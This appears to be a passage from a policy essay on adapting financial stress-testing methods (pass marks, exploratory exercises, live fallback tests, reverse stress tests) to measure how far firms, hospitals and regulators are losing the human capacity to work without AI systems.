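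Most firms would probably say they would pay more. This works for one firm, but when all ten do it, they mainly bid for the same people. Higher pay might bring some reviewers out of retirement, but even if 500 came back, the pool would cover only half the demand. Contracts with recruitment agencies wouldn't add anyone if the agencies relied on the same 1,000 people. Firms would do better to train more reviewers in advance, pay jointly for a reserve, or agree which applications to handle first. A firm that considers only its own plan has little reason to suggest any of these.

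The firms would have to submit new figures in round two, which the Bank of England did not require in the CBES. Otherwise the published results would still include 3,000 hires from a pool of 1,000 reviewers. The firms should also allow for the pool shrinking. If 15% of the reviewers leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 440 remain after five years, enough for about 15% of the 3,000 hires.

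A rumour could start the scramble before the supplier withdraws anything. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail take out their money and make it fail. Firms that expected to lose their AI service might likewise rush to hire, and the late ones would find no one left to hire. A supervisor might set off such a rush by publishing the results of round two. That could be good if the AI still worked, because higher pay would encourage people to train as reviewers before there was an emergency.

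A central bank would also have to look beyond the firms it supervises. If hospitals and courts needed another 2,000 people from the same pool, that pool could meet only a fifth of total demand, but a central bank that tested only the ten lenders would still estimate a third.

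## Exploratory exercise or recurring test with a pass mark

Once a supervisor learns that ten lenders all plan to hire from the same 1,000 reviewers, it could publish the finding and leave the lenders to act on it, as supervisors do with climate exercises. Or it could follow the approach used in capital stress tests by setting a minimum number of trained staff for each lender, checking every year and penalising any lender that falls short.

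A capital stress test combines a pass mark with a regular schedule, consequences for capital and months of close questioning by supervisors. The designer of an AI dependence test could keep some of these features and drop others. Evidence from banking suggests that the questioning matters at least as much as the pass mark.

### What could go wrong with a pass mark

A supervisor can't set a pass mark without a way to measure how much influence people have lost to AI, and there is no agreed measure. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes one for a single person who takes advice from an AI system. It is what the person could have achieved without the adviser minus what they can expect to achieve with it, both judged by the person's original goals. The definition is clear, but a supervisor can't observe what the person could have achieved without the adviser. Even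 for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for research to define gradual disempowerment formally.

Financial supervisors have a milder version of this problem. They can describe crisis prevention only in very general terms, as Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) point out in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, and a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. Supervisors therefore have few past crises to help them choose a pass mark, while for AI dependence there is no record at all.

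Banks also adapt to whatever the supervisor measures. In the EU-wide stress test, each bank estimates its own losses under a common scenario, and supervisors then challenge the figures. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the 2014 and 2016 rounds. The banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario also cut their losses most by changing their models. Their share prices rose more after the results, but so did the cost of insuring their debt against default. Investors apparently expected these banks to face lower capital requirements but not to be safer.

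In *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking*, Kok, Müller and Pancaro (2019) found the same pattern in confidential data on 85 banks, though they caution that the method ignores the default rates each bank started from. The 2016 round had no formal pass mark, but supervisors published the results and used them in decisions about capital, which seems to have given banks enough reason to game the exercise.

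Some banks also improve their figures just before the test. *Gaming the Test?* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) reports that the weakest quarter of banks raised their core capital ratios by two percentage points in the run-up, while the strongest quarter did nothing unusual. An insurer could similarly run a refresher course for staff the month before a test and let the skills lapse afterwards, or list as qualified anyone who once passed the training.

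Without a penalty, a firm has less reason to do any of this. It can admit that it doesn't know whether its staff could still assess claims unaided, which is probably the most useful thing a supervisor could learn in the first year. But firms may still not be candid. In the CBES, they mostly resubmitted their published climate plans.

A test with a pass mark also tends to assess firms one at a time. All ten lenders could pass by showing contracts with recruitment agencies that rely on the same reviewers. The first SWES had two rounds for this reason, and according to a Bank of England speech in January 2025, they showed how firms' forced sales can make a shock worse. The speech also notes that Credit Suisse passed many stress tests and then failed for reasons other than a lack of capital. Similarly, a lender could have plenty of reviewers who can't work without its AI system because only that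 system can retrieve the customers' files.

### What a recurring test can force

The best argument for a pass mark is that a firm may know about a problem and still not pay to fix it. A firm that discovers a shortage of reviewers has to spend money now to prepare for an emergency that may never come. Danielsson and Uthemann describe the same difficulty with financial crises, where large spending to prevent a distant event is hard to justify. If the law sets a minimum, a manager who wants to keep a training scheme can point to the rule, and competitors can't undercut the firm by closing theirs.

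Repeating the exercise can also show whether people are getting worse at working without AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends tracking how well people perform unaided after months of using AI. If their output with AI rises while their unaided performance falls, the firm is losing its fallback, even though its productivity figures look excellent. A single exercise can't show this, and irregular exercises aren't much better. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* reports that when US regulators began testing most banks only every second year, the gaps made the results harder to follow over time.

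A test can be useful even if most banks pass it. In the model in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), a regulator keeps enough of its method secret that banks choose a sensible level of risk beforehand, and most of them pass. Kok and colleagues compared 63 banks in the 2016 EU-wide test with 69 smaller untested banks, before and after the test. The tested banks reduced their risk-weighted assets, as a share of their exposures, by about 4.2 percentage points more than the others. The reduction seems to have been larger at banks that supervisors questioned more closely.

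But a pass mark can stop having an effect while the test continues. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing more about its stress-test models and scenarios. Michael Barr, one of its governors, objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that this would make the test an "ossified exercise" and let banks game it. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave banks' stress-test buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could take public comments on its models into account. It would normally have used the 2026 test to update the buffers, but that year the test had no effect on them. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the existing levels outdated.

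A supervisor of AI dependence would also have to decide what happens to a firm that fails the test. A bank that is short of capital can rebuild it fairly quickly by cutting its dividend, but a firm without claims assessors can't hire trained ones if nobody has trained them. A fine would leave the firm less to spend on training. Banning further staff cuts until it recovers would make more sense.

### Scrutiny without a mark

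The ECB set no pass mark for its 2024 cyber stress test, which makes the test close to an experiment on whether one is necessary. The test simulated an attack that disabled a bank's critical systems and examined how the bank would recover. All 109 participating banks answered 395 questions, and 28 of them also had to restore systems in a live test. The ECB promised that the results would not directly affect capital guidance and kept each bank's results confidential.

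In *Disciplining digital risk*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used confidential data to track what the banks did after the ECB announced the test in March 2023. They identified "laggards", banks that had spent less on cybersecurity than their size, finances and other characteristics would predict. After the announcement, average spending rose by about 45%, and spending by laggards rose by 81% relative to the other banks. Laggards also relied less on outsourcing and stabilised their specialist staff, according to the paper's official summary. A supervisor would want a similar response from a firm that is losing the ability to work without AI.

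The effect came almost entirely from laggards that faced intensive follow-up. Laggards that received little attention showed no significant change. Abidi and colleagues conclude that banks responded to the prospect of close examination. The test could still have consequences for banks, because the findings went into the ECB's annual review of each bank, which can lead to higher capital requirements later.

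Other explanations are possible. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gave lagging firms a separate reason to catch up, although it can't easily explain why only those that supervisors questioned closely did so. Supervisors also didn't choose those firms at random, and higher spending doesn't necessarily mean faster recovery. Still, the study is better evidence than anything from the climate exercises that a test without a pass mark can change what firms do. It also suggests that an AI exercise would achieve little if supervisors only collected the forms.

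UK supervisors already have a similar power. The Bank of England explains that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can increase a bank's capital buffer if it judges the bank's risk management and governance to be significantly weak. In principle, the PRA could do this to a bank that has no credible plan for coping with the loss of its AI systems, without first estimating how much money the bank would lose.

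### How much warning would a test give?

In an invented example, a firm can do all its work without AI in year 0, and this capacity then shrinks by 15% a year. Its supervisor has set a floor of 50%. After t years the remaining capacity is 0.85ᵗ, so the firm reaches the floor after:

t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.85 ≈ 4.3 years

Each year the supervisor projects the firm's capacity three years ahead, assuming the same rate of decline, and fails the firm if the projection is below 50%.

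| Year of test | Capacity now | Projected capacity in three years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61% | Pass |
| 1 | 85% | 52% | Pass |
| 2 | 72% | 44% | Fail |

The test gives enough warning for some occupations but not others, depending on how long it takes to train replacements. The firm first fails in year 2, about 2.3 years before it reaches the floor. If training takes two years, replacements arrive in year 4, when capacity is 52%, about three months before the firm would reach the floor. If training takes four years, they arrive in year 6, when capacity is 38% and the firm has been below the floor for 1.7 years.

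A five-year horizon would fix this, because the firm would fail in year 0 and have 4.3 years to act. But a longer horizon helps less if the tests are far apart. If the supervisor kept the three-year horizon and tested only in years 1 and 3, the firm would pass the first test and fail the second, with 1.3 years left to act.

Results also take time. The Bank of England's capital stress test takes 11 months, and a delay that long would cut the warning in the yearly test from 2.3 years to 1.3, too little even for the two-year rebuild. To be sure of enough warning, a supervisor needs:

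horizon ≥ time to rebuild + gap between tests + time to produce results

For a two-year rebuild, a yearly test and an 11-month delay, that comes to 3.9 years. For a four-year rebuild it comes to 5.9.

For banks, however, the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) at the London School of Economics recommends three-year scenarios as good practice, partly because forecasts become less reliable beyond that. A supervisor could use a longer period for staffing, since retirements and training places are easier to project than loan losses, but would find it harder to project how fast people lose their skills.

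The 15% rate is relatively high compared with what researchers have assumed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) uses 8% a year for the erosion of an institution's capacity and 9% for atrophy from disuse, and tries values of up to 15%. At 8%, the firm would take 8.3 years to reach the floor.

Actual skills may fade much faster or slower. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) fitted a model of skill loss to earlier studies. It estimated a loss of 0.2% a month for airline pilots, or about 2.4% a year, and 2% a week for doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. The estimate for doctors is based on their detection rate for precancerous growths, which was 21% lower without AI after 12 weeks. If they kept losing 2% a week, which is a big extrapolation, they would lose half their ability in about eight months, between one yearly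 test and the next.

The model also predicts that people's skills collapse abruptly once AI becomes good enough, and then recover very slowly, because relearning is hard for someone with little skill left. The evidence for this is weak, since the main check uses school mathematics scores and internet use in 15 countries, a very different setting from claims assessors using AI. But even a modest acceleration would shorten the firm's warning. If its decline doubled to 30% a year after year 2, the firm would reach the floor in year 3 and would have had one year's notice from the failed test.

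### Exploration first, a mark later

An exploratory exercise could supply the facts needed to set a pass mark. Firms could work out which functions they can't do without, how to count the people able to perform them, and how long it takes to train more. Training time then determines how long a period the later test has to cover.

The supervisor could repeat the count before attaching any penalty to it. If two assessors visit the same insurer separately and one finds 90 capable people while the other finds 30, whether the insurer meets a floor of 60 would depend mostly on which assessor visited. The loss estimates in the CBES were also too inconsistent to support a pass mark.

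Mehta recommends a similar sequence for AI laboratories, starting with a voluntary pilot that later becomes law. Requirements would normally follow recent trends, because a fixed threshold gives firms an incentive to stay just short of it. Regulators could tighten the rules at once if a model crossed a danger level announced in advance.

Mehta considers gaming the most important way the scheme could fail, and borrows a defence from banking. Under the latest international rules, a bank that uses its own models can't report risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. A supervisor of AI dependence could publish a standard count, such as the number of people who have completed 50 claims without AI in the past year, and limit how far a firm's own count may exceed it. Mehta writes that a critic might object that ratios and buffers would lend AI governance "the appearance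 of rigour" without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta responds by treating the numbers as provisional and using pilot exercises to test and correct them.

One weakness of the staged approach is that the second stage may never happen. The Bank of England, for example, hasn't repeated the CBES. The organisers could reduce that risk by setting the date of the next exercise before the first one starts.

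The other weakness is that firms will be less candid if they expect a pass mark to follow. They have a reason to underreport their capacity if they think the floor will be half of what they report at the start, and to overreport it if they expect the floor to be a fixed number of staff. Basing the floor on the work a firm must get through in an emergency would at least remove the reason to underreport.

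### Live tests beside a longer exercise

A supervisor can start testing before it finishes exploring. UK financial firms must already identify their important services and set an impact tolerance (the most disruption they could tolerate) for each. They must also show that they can stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that these rules already cover AI systems and that many firms probably aren't applying them to AI.

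An impact tolerance is a kind of pass mark, and setting one doesn't require a theory of disempowerment. It must cover more than time offline, though. Shelby gives the example of a credit model that keeps returning decisions promptly, but the decisions get worse because the firm has moved into a new group of customers. This failure would not breach a tolerance defined only in hours.

Shelby also warns of "fictional" fallbacks, where a firm's plan relies on people or systems that no longer exist. A bank might replace a rules-based program for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and shut down the old program. Or it might keep a call centre as a backup for its AI assistant but cut a few staff each year, until the centre can't handle the calls. Shelby proposes exercising the fallback regularly, which would expose both problems.

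A live test alone comes too late, because it measures only present capacity. The invented firm would still pass in year 4, at 52%, and fail in year 5, about nine months after reaching the floor. But live results would make the projections more accurate. If the firm reports 72% in year 2 but scores 60% on a live test, it would reach the floor in 1.1 years at the same rate of decline, about half the time its own figures imply.

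Live tests also give people practice. In Park and colleagues' simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. One test day a year is far less practice than that, so a supervisor shouldn't expect the test to maintain the skills it measures.

Reverse stress testing, in which supervisors start from a bad outcome and work back to what would cause it, lets them track change without setting a pass mark. Suppose a bank receives 4,000 loan applications a day and has 100 officers who can each handle 20 without AI. If the AI fails, the backlog grows by 2,000 a day. If a backlog of 20,000 would be unmanageable, the bank lasts ten days. A year later, with 85 officers, it lasts 8.7 days, and the supervisor can see this decline before anyone has agreed how many days are enough.

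The longer exploratory exercise would then cover what no single firm's live test can, such as ten firms competing for the same staff. The Bank of England already expects its stress tests to inform one another. It can use an exploratory exercise to examine a weakness found in a capital stress test, and it can try out a risk in a desk-based exercise before adding it to a capital test.

### Who could compel participation outside finance?

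The Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority license and question the banks they test, and can penalise them. Even so, the private markets SWES is voluntary. Hospitals, courts and electricity companies answer to other authorities, and no single supervisor has comparable powers over all of them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, both rely on narrow or ambiguous ideas of systemic risk, and they want broader assessments that explicitly include collective harms. But even a much broader assessment of a model couldn't establish whether a hospital in Lyon still has enough radiologists to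 read its scans, because only the hospital has that information.

The United States has less to build on, because neither of the agencies in Mehta's proposal can currently compel AI laboratories to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, would receive the reports, and CAISI, a federal AI testing body, would assess them. Mehta therefore starts with volunteers. A voluntary pilot can produce a method for lawmakers to adopt, but it is a poor guide to how exposed a country is, because the organisations that have kept their staff are the most likely to sign up.

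Mandatory reporting has dangers too. Mehta warns that a government could use a safety reporting system for surveillance or to punish companies it dislikes. He suggests legal limits on how officials use the data and an expiry date, so that the scheme ends unless lawmakers renew it. A register of which hospitals and power companies couldn't function without AI would also be useful to an attacker.

Even without a new general law, governments could make participation a condition of public funding or contracts, and existing regulators could add a live test to their inspections where their powers allow it. Governments could start most simply with their own tax and benefits offices, which ministers can usually instruct directly.

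A regulator with the power to order a test may still be unable to act on the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch a system off but find that right very hard to use, because it has no workable alternative to the system. A regulator would be in the same position with a hospital that failed the test. It couldn't close the hospital, since patients would have nowhere else to go, and it couldn't order the hospital to stop using AI until the staff were trained to take over.
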